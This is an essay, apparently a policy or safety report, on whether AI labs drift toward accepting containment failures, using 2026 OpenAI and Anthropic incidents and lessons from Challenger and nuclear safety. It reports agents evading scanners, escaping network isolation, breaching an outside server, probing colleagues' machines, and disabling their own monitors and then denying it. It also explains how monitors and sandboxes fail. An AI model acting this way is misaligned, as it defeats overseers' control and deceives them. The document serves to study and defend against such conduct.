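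In another case, the model disguised a credential so that an automated scanner would not recognize it. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence did not. It suspended internal use, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it. The user, who wants the task finished, then decides whether the alert was false and the work can continue.

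Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct but gives no figures. It also acknowledges that the model did not always repeat what it had done the first time. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be low severity. In one of these cases, the model tried without a good reason to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out.

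OpenAI does not explain these ratings. If it based them on the lack of damage, it was reasoning much as NASA did when it counted safe landings. This restart comes closer to Vaughan's cycle than the others do, because OpenAI saw the model overstep its limits, reviewed the evidence, judged the remaining misconduct tolerable and went on using the model. It has since adjusted the monitor to interrupt users less often. OpenAI says this did not weaken the safeguards, but it has published nothing that would let anyone check that claim.

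On July 20, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring employees' access to its long-running model several weeks earlier. That same day, its responders found the stolen credentials that linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. The statement may still have been accurate, because it covered only employees' use of that model. But at about the time OpenAI was restoring access with closer monitoring, agents in its capability evaluations were taking over the package server, and it monitored those agents much less. OpenAI had learned that persistent models try to get around restrictions, but it had acted on this only in the setting where it first noticed the problem.

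### What OpenAI stopped and changed after the breach

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI paused all research-cluster runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided one workload at a time what else could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

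The breach was one trigger for the August pause. Another came on August 7, when OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. This is the most serious level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) described the August pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. The earlier suspension had stopped employees from using a model but had not stopped any model's training.

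OpenAI's new rules required stronger sandboxes for code written by a model and for any software that a model's output might compromise. The company also changed its network so that breaking into one workload or service should no longer be enough to reach the internet, as breaking into the package server had been. The strictest rules applied to Astra and all cybersecurity work. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers moved them to the new environments, and OpenAI moved its safety research first. It said the changes had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

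Monitoring of written reasoning and actions became compulsory for RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, it also became compulsory for all other tool use. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something suspicious. With the 30-minute rule for pausing a run after a top-priority alert, that allows about an hour from detection to pause. On July 19, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. A one-hour response might have limited the Hugging Face breach if a monitor had noticed the agents early.

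The rule also reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced the night before the Challenger launch. But it is unclear from OpenAI's description who decides if the safety, security and research teams disagree, and the research team may be waiting for the run's results. At the end of August, OpenAI still listed clearer stop authority as unfinished work.

OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company said it wanted the policy to bring together its safeguards for training and for release. A policy that covers training more fully could well be stricter, but OpenAI was changing the framework just as one of its models approached the framework's highest threshold. The airline industry's longer greasing intervals show that departures from an old standard can go unrecorded once the standard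 is revised, so the old text needs to remain available for comparison.

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller runs to look for more evidence that its models would behave as intended. Its later post *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the end of the hold to August 28. Six days later, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers. In its policy newsletter, OpenAI had presented the slower pace as part of responsible development, adding, "The point is not to stop progress", and had also announced that its business was at an inflection point. OpenAI had commercial reasons to restart quickly, though nothing it has published shows that they determined the date.

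Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on July 23 and, according to its August post on alignment and security, also paused some of its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It halted the evaluations in response to another company's accident, apparently before it had confirmed any of its own. NASA and Pirbright, by contrast, stopped to examine barriers they already doubted only after disasters of their own.

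### The September incident and the 11-day pause

On September 20, about a month after OpenAI announced its stricter isolation, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI may have paused for both reasons, but its own account cites the September incident.

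BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the internet access to a configuration error. In August, OpenAI had promised a network in which one compromised workload or service would not be enough to reach the internet. A configuration error is a different kind of fault, but it is at least as common, and one had probably also left Irregular's test environments open. OpenAI had said it had only started putting the August controls in place, so the affected run may not yet have had all of them.

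During the pause, OpenAI moved its training and evaluation into offline environments and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them to expose weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the weaknesses they found included ways out of hardened virtual machines. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents had also moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them.

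These results show that the defences OpenAI announced in August still had serious holes in September, but also that OpenAI had begun to look for them in the right way. Unlike Dugway's staff, who relied on a weak check, OpenAI assumed that its barriers might fail and used strong attackers to prove it. The resulting evidence was far better than the three rejected connections from before the July restart.

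One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had fixed the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version. Anyone running the published version therefore still had the latent error for about seven months. The developers released corrected versions after OpenAI reported the flaw.

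OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and restarted training and internal use on October 1. It said it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This claim is narrower than saying the environments are offline. There could still be a hidden route that takes effort to find, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. Persistent agents can spend days looking for the first kind, and stopping them from using the second depends on someone responding to the monitors' alert in time. A more capable model might also find routes that the red-teaming agents missed, so the exercise needs repeating with each new model.

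OpenAI gave up more than 11 days of training because of the pause. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On October 3 and 6, agents doing internal coding work at OpenAI disabled or weakened tools meant to detect misconduct, and one then denied it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the incidents on October 20, along with several similar cases that had exposed a gap in its oversight.

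OpenAI said it was still trying to determine whether the agents had followed their instructions too eagerly or had a particular tendency to avoid monitoring. Clearer instructions might be enough for an overeager agent, but an agent inclined to avoid monitoring would need monitors that it has no permission to change. Until OpenAI knows which explanation is right, using such monitors is safer because they work in either case.

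The first incident came two days after OpenAI restored internal use of its most advanced models on October 1. The restart depended partly on monitors meant to detect an agent's attempt to escape, which OpenAI had tested in its training and evaluation environments. The October incidents occurred in ordinary coding work, so they do not show that the tests were wrong. However, they repeat the pattern from early July, when OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in one part of the company and agents got around those in another.

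OpenAI also wrote in August that it expected AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Models doing this work would need access to the company's monitoring and security tools. The October incidents are a reason to limit which of those tools an agent can change without human approval.

### How much outsiders had checked

Most of what is known about the pauses comes from the companies. OpenAI chose the red-teaming exercise, ran it with its own models, decided which flaws were serious and reported the result. The Brotli flaw is an exception, because Brotli's developers published their own record of it and anyone can examine the corrected software. The contest entry that the long-running model posted was also public, but outsiders cannot use either to judge whether OpenAI's training environments were safe enough to restart on October 1.

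METR and Redwood Research, whose staff had also investigated the breach, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company between July 21 and August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

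The review covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21, so it could not support the restarts in August and October. It did show that the original system was weaker than OpenAI may have believed. OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to redact the broad summary released to the public. The researchers could not disclose what the company had removed, although during the investigation of the breach they had been able to say whether a redaction affected their conclusions.

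OpenAI had promised to let outside assessors work inside the company, but apparently not all of them were in place when training restarted. In an October 9 statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it was still finalizing contracts with them. Assessors who start after a restart can examine the evidence for it only after the company has acted on its own judgment.

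In the same statement, OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, at about the time training resumed. It said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this. Korbak, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), wrote that he had been METR's main technical contact during the investigation of the breach. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR.

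Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff had examined the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages in some chats with an outside safety researcher. The messages are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was protecting trade secrets or punishing people for being too open. Whatever the reason, employees who saw a colleague lose his job over contact with an outside reviewer may say less to the next one, which would add to structural secrecy.

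The three researchers had also warned that new model designs might make a model's reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI's August remedies rely heavily on monitors that read this reasoning. If a later model writes its reasoning in a form that neither people nor monitors can understand, that layer of containment will weaken even if every monitor stays switched on. OpenAI agrees that the whole industry must commit to keeping models' reasoning readable, but has not said it would stop using a design that made monitoring harder.

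### Two readings of the pauses

By September, OpenAI may have started to respond to warnings as it should. In May and June, staff saw agents get around the network rules and let the runs continue. In September, the company stopped work on all of its most capable models because a single agent had gained limited internet access, although no damage was reported. NASA did the opposite, accepting deeper erosion as the years passed. Under baseline shift, a company needs a worse event each time before it reacts, but OpenAI stopped more work in September over a much smaller event than the July breach.

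The other reading is that the pauses had become part of the routine. OpenAI restored the long-running model, and agents in another part of the company broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI strengthened its research environments in August, and a research model reached the internet in September. It restarted again on October 1, and an agent weakened its monitoring two days later. Each time, the company itself judged its repairs sufficient. It also had customers to serve and competitors to worry about, and it was preparing or releasing new models throughout the period.

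Counting incidents cannot show which of these readings is right, because better monitoring finds more of them. Suppose agents get past their limits ten times a month. If staff notice one case in ten, the company will report about one incident a month. If new monitors catch half, it will report five, although containment is no worse. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, but that figure came from a broad review begun after the July breach and may include many old cases. It is therefore weak evidence of whether containment was tighter in October than in July.

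The September access and the October interference were failures of network isolation and monitoring, both of which OpenAI had just strengthened. This suggests that the August repairs were incomplete, but not that anyone had come to accept such failures. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped, searched for related faults and repaired those it found, which Vaughan's cycle does not predict.

OpenAI's pauses did more than the shuttle launch constraint that Mulloy repeatedly waived, because engineers changed something before each restart. The restarts would start to resemble Mulloy's waivers if the changes became smaller, or if the company began restarting because the last restart had gone well enough.

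## Measures against drift and how to tell drift from learning

OpenAI's pauses could mean that the company is learning or that it has grown used to restarting. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) propose a test for telling the two apart in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They argue that AI companies are prone to drift toward failure however capable their models become, and that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift.

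### Four mechanisms and a proposed test

Their argument rests on three disasters: Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They find four mechanisms. The first two, production pressure and structural secrecy, are Vaughan's concepts. The third, false assurance from prior success, means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. The fourth, erosion of independent oversight, occurs when a regulator and the industry it regulates become less adversarial and more collaborative. In the 737 MAX case, Boeing employees acting for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers who objected.

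Barkett and colleagues see the same self-certification at AI companies, which write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. "Erosion" is an odd word for this, since these companies never had a strong regulator.

The paper acknowledges that its evidence is only consistent with drift and that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers also leave, and policies also change, at companies that are learning. The paper chose its disasters for the quality of the records, so the objection about hindsight applies. It also cites the review by Sedlar's team as finding these dynamics in every industry examined, but that review covered only papers that already used the idea.

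Barkett and colleagues' test compares the dates and direction of policy changes with outside events. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and should qualify or strengthen its thresholds. If it is drifting, its revisions should follow competitive events, make the wording more permissive, and further entrench clauses that let the company adjust to its rivals. They leave running the test to others.

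### Anthropic's narrower rule on insiders

Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its safeguards is a useful test case for telling drift from learning. ASL-3, the third level of the company's safeguards, applies when it cannot rule out that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons such as biological ones. The security part of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Containment is meant to stop the model itself from getting out, but it uses some of the same barriers.

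In the March 31, 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to mitigate most insider risk and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025), in force from May 14, excludes all "sophisticated" insiders, which it defines as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Because the definition depends on access, not skill, an ordinary engineer with the right permissions falls outside the standard. On May 22, eight days after this version took effect, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 to its new model, Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

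Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" and published its reasons. It said the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also said few employees could steal the weights. For models that can automate AI research, the company was more worried about sabotage by the model than about theft.

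The revision's timing looks more like drift than learning. The changelog lists no new incident or experiment, and a product launch followed within days. But one coincidence is weak evidence. If a company launches a model every 60 days, a revision on a random date has about a 13 percent chance (8/60) of falling in the eight days before a launch. Three such revisions in a row would happen by chance only about once in 400 times. Even three would not prove drift, because staff also reread the standard when they are about to apply it to a launch, and they may find real mistakes.

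Anthropic loosened its published security promise, but it still protected Claude Opus 4 more strictly than its previous model. It applied ASL-3 as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed it. The new controls required two people to authorize access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Anthropic also promised more work on the threat from sophisticated insiders.

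The stated reasons are weaker for later models, because ASL-3 security stays in force until a model reaches the next threshold, and theft matters more as models approach it. Anthropic's changelog omits two facts that would help outsiders judge the change: how many employees could request access, and whether an audit had found that the company could not meet the old wording.

More revisions should make the test more informative, and Anthropic logs them publicly. Some went in both directions at once:

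| Effective date | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Time limit for repeating full assessments goes from three months to six | New threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programs |
| May 2025 | Insiders with access to the weights excluded | None |
| April 29, 2026 | None | An outside trust may request external reviews and approves the reviewers |
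| July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Public reports must show where text is missing |

In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the assessment interval after finishing its latest round three days late. That resembles the way Alaska Airlines kept lengthening the interval between greasings. But Anthropic said the short interval had made teams rush, and a slower, more thorough test may well be safer. Two careful people could disagree about which of these changes matter most and score the same table differently.

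The clause on competitors fits the prediction of drift more clearly. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". The subject has become a more established part of the policy, though an appendix can also bind a company more tightly than a footnote.

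The test's larger weakness is that it examines only published policies. The payroll team's list of network destinations could double without anyone changing a policy. A company could apply the same test internally by comparing the dates of its exceptions with those of its deadlines and incidents, provided it records the dates.

### Exceptions that expire and isolation that someone has tested

If the firewall enforces an expiry date, a forgotten entry on the payroll list closes instead of staying open. US nuclear plants follow a similar rule. If one of a reactor's emergency cooling trains (a set of pumps and valves) stops working, operators typically have 72 hours to restore it before they must begin shutting down the reactor.

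Expiry alone is not enough. Mulloy's waivers of the launch constraint each expired after one flight, and he issued a new one each time. A renewal should therefore require new evidence and the approval of someone who is not waiting for the run's results. That person should compare the current 86 destinations with the original 40, not with last quarter's 78. If each entry expires monthly and takes ten minutes to review, all 86 take about 14 hours a month. Reviewers who find that tedious may start approving everything, as many users of coding agents did, so the team also has to reduce the need for exceptions, for instance by making it quicker to add packages to the mirror.

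Testing the isolation takes less work. Before each run, a script inside the sandbox tries to load a public web page, send a file out through the package server and contact another run. The run starts only if every attempt fails and sets off an alarm. Irregular's environments would have failed this check. But the script covers only routes its writers thought of, and an agent may find others, as one did after OpenAI rebuilt its package server. Red-teaming like OpenAI's in September finds more routes but takes days, so it suits each new model or major network change, while the script is used before every run.

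Nuclear operators test containment by pumping air into the sealed building around a reactor and measuring how much leaks out. US rules originally required three such tests in ten years. From 1995, regulators let plants with good results test once in ten years, and later once in fifteen. This was probably learning rather than drift, because the regulators had evidence that smaller tests on individual valves and seals already caught nearly all leaks. An AI company would find it harder to justify such long intervals, because the contents of a sandbox change more from year to year than those of a reactor building.

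### Authority to stop and practice in using it

Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to report to managers who are not responsible for release dates, and to have the power to halt a deployment even if the people responsible for shipping it object. Those people could not override the halt. They also want objections to go up a separate chain of command and receive written replies. Under these rules, Boisjoly's memo about the O-rings might have reached someone outside Thiokol who had to answer it.

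NASA tried something similar after Columbia. The accident board had recommended an independent technical authority that would control all waivers of technical standards and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that a damaged shuttle's crew could shelter at the space station. Discovery flew in July and returned safely, but one safe flight is little evidence of who was right.

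The reform ensured that the objection reached the top of the agency, which had not happened in 1986, and Griffin had to take responsibility for his decision. It did not give the objectors a veto. If an AI company wants stop authority to be more than advice, it has to say who can restart a run, and that person should not be the run's owner. This means some runs will stop for no good reason. Staff also need to know that a false alarm will not count against them, or they will hesitate the next time.

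Rehearsals show whether this authority works. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to exercises for incidents that include pausing training, and US nuclear plants must hold a full emergency exercise every two years. But operators at Three Mile Island had trained for the faults they expected and then faced a combination they had not expected. A useful drill would therefore be unannounced, involve confusing evidence, and stop a run that somebody badly wants to finish. It should also measure the time from the alert to the last agent stopping. Each drill wastes some computing time, but a company that exempts its most important runs will learn least about the runs where pressure is greatest.

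### Records, investigators and reports without blame

Anthropic and METR could re-examine old evaluations in the summer of 2026 only because they had kept the transcripts. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack an agent's written reasoning or browsing history because these may be sensitive. Storing such records costs money. It also puts private data at risk, so access needs to be limited.

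A company that trains on the reasoning it monitors may also make that record unreliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalized models for reasoning about cheating, and the models learned to hide it. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as security-critical infrastructure, because agents had begun to cover up misbehavior. At a minimum, an agent should not have permission to edit its own log. To study drift, investigators also need a record of which staff saw an alert, what they decided and why. That record was largely missing for OpenAI's decisions in May and June.

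METR proposed on July 28 that companies log serious incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. A full investigation could take weeks or months. METR has an interest in the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate for this work, but it had also documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. METR's questions are mostly about why the model misbehaved, and an investigation of drift would have to spend as long on why people let the run continue.

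Barkett and colleagues go further and propose a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings. Such a body would not need an invitation to investigate, unlike the investigators of the Hugging Face breach. Companies would lose control over embarrassing facts and perhaps some trade secrets, which may be why they can't be expected to set it up voluntarily.

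No-fault reporting can reveal a weak practice before something goes wrong and prompts an investigation. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and the FAA generally does not penalize people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. This lets pilots admit mistakes that crash investigators would never have heard about. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how common a problem is.

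Anthropic's staff can anonymously report breaches of its scaling policy, and in 2026 the company added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. These channels help when people already suspect a violation. They are less suited to drift, in which a practice that seems odd may be approved or may break no written rule. An engineer who notices that every expiry date is blank needs a way to say so without accusing a colleague.

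### Safety cases and the danger of assuming the answer

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. For the payroll test, the main claim might be that no agent can affect anything outside the sandbox. Narrower claims, each with a test result and a date, would support it. One might be that the package server cannot forward requests to the internet.

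This lets people see which decisions depend on which assumptions. If OpenAI had written down that leaving its filters off depended on the sandbox, the June 27 alert would have given somebody a clear reason to reopen that decision. The team would also have to show again for each new model that the argument holds, which is what Barkett and colleagues mean by treating past deployments as precedent and not as proof.

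A safety case can also become a long defense of a decision people have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had undermined it by assuming the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years.

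An outside reviewer paid to find the weakest premise would help, but reviews can be slow. METR reviewed two parts of the risk report that Anthropic shared on August 14, 2026, and published its reviews on October 20 and November 5, 67 and 83 days later. Reviews that late can improve the next report but not decisions the company has already made. Waiting for them would delay a launch by months, so companies will probably reserve full safety cases for their riskiest runs.

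### Whether discipline can last

All these measures depend on people continuing to take them seriously, and researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether organizations can manage that. Todd La Porte, a political scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, all of which ran dangerous operations with remarkably few accidents. They found constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let the person closest to a problem decide. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could halt landings. Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist, attributed this reliability to habits of mind, above all a preoccupation with small failures. Supporters of this view call organizations like these high-reliability organizations.

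Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are so complex that faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly coupled that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding complexity. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared Perrow's theory with high reliability theory using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found many near-disasters behind an apparently excellent record. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a bear on the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The sabotage alarm spread to other bases, and in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the alarm that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

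La Porte replied that his group had never claimed discipline could eliminate accidents, only that some organizations did far better than theory predicted. The theories are hard to test against each other because admirers of a disciplined organization can blame any accident on a lapse in discipline, while Perrow's followers can attribute a lack of accidents to luck.

The sceptics currently have the stronger case on AI containment. The organizations La Porte studied operated fairly stable technology, trained people on it for years and faced little commercial competition, whereas an AI laboratory replaces its most dangerous component every few months. OpenAI's shared package server and the speed of the Hugging Face breach come close to what Perrow meant by complexity and tight coupling.

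Perrow's argument also suggests simplifying the system before asking people to be vigilant, for example with the read-only package store that Keirstead recommended. Staff then have fewer routes to watch, and the habits that La Porte and Weick admired have a better chance of working. Discipline still matters for the remaining connections, as AISI's quick response to its alert in July showed.

### One request for network access, handled twice

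At four o'clock on a Friday, the engineer running the payroll test finds that the agents need a package for reading old tax tables. The package is missing from the mirror but available on a public code-hosting site. Results are due on Monday, and the list already has 86 destinations.

In a drifting process, she asks a colleague in the team's chat to approve the site. He approves it because the list already includes two similar sites and a third seems no riskier. The form accepts a blank expiry date. Two hundred agents work all weekend and nothing bad happens. On Monday the team delivers its results and forgets the entry. A month later, another team, reassured by the sandbox's clean record, uses it for a stronger model. Nobody has noticed that the site accepts uploads as well as downloads, so an agent could use it to send data out.

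In a process that resists drift, the requester states on the form which part of the original standard the request departs from and when the departure will end. The form goes to a reviewer who does not work for the test's owner. The reviewer asks whether somebody could add the package to the mirror instead, but the mirror's maintainer is away until Monday. The reviewer therefore allows only this model to use one address, for downloads only, until nine on Monday morning. The request counts as the 47th addition to the original 40 destinations, and the reviewer tells the owner that the next request will have to wait for the mirror.

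Before the run, the isolation script tries to upload a harmless file to the site. The upload succeeds because the engineer has allowed the whole site by mistake, so the run cannot start. She corrects the rule, and when the script runs again at nearly eight in the evening, it fails to send anything out and the alarm rings as it should.

On Sunday an agent tries to reach a second address, and the engineer on call pauses all two hundred copies without phoning the owner first. She finds after forty minutes that the package was only checking for an update. She leaves the second address blocked, records what she found, and gets the reviewer's agreement to restart. The owner gets his results on Monday afternoon instead of in the morning. The firewall has already closed the route, and the package is in the mirror for the next test.
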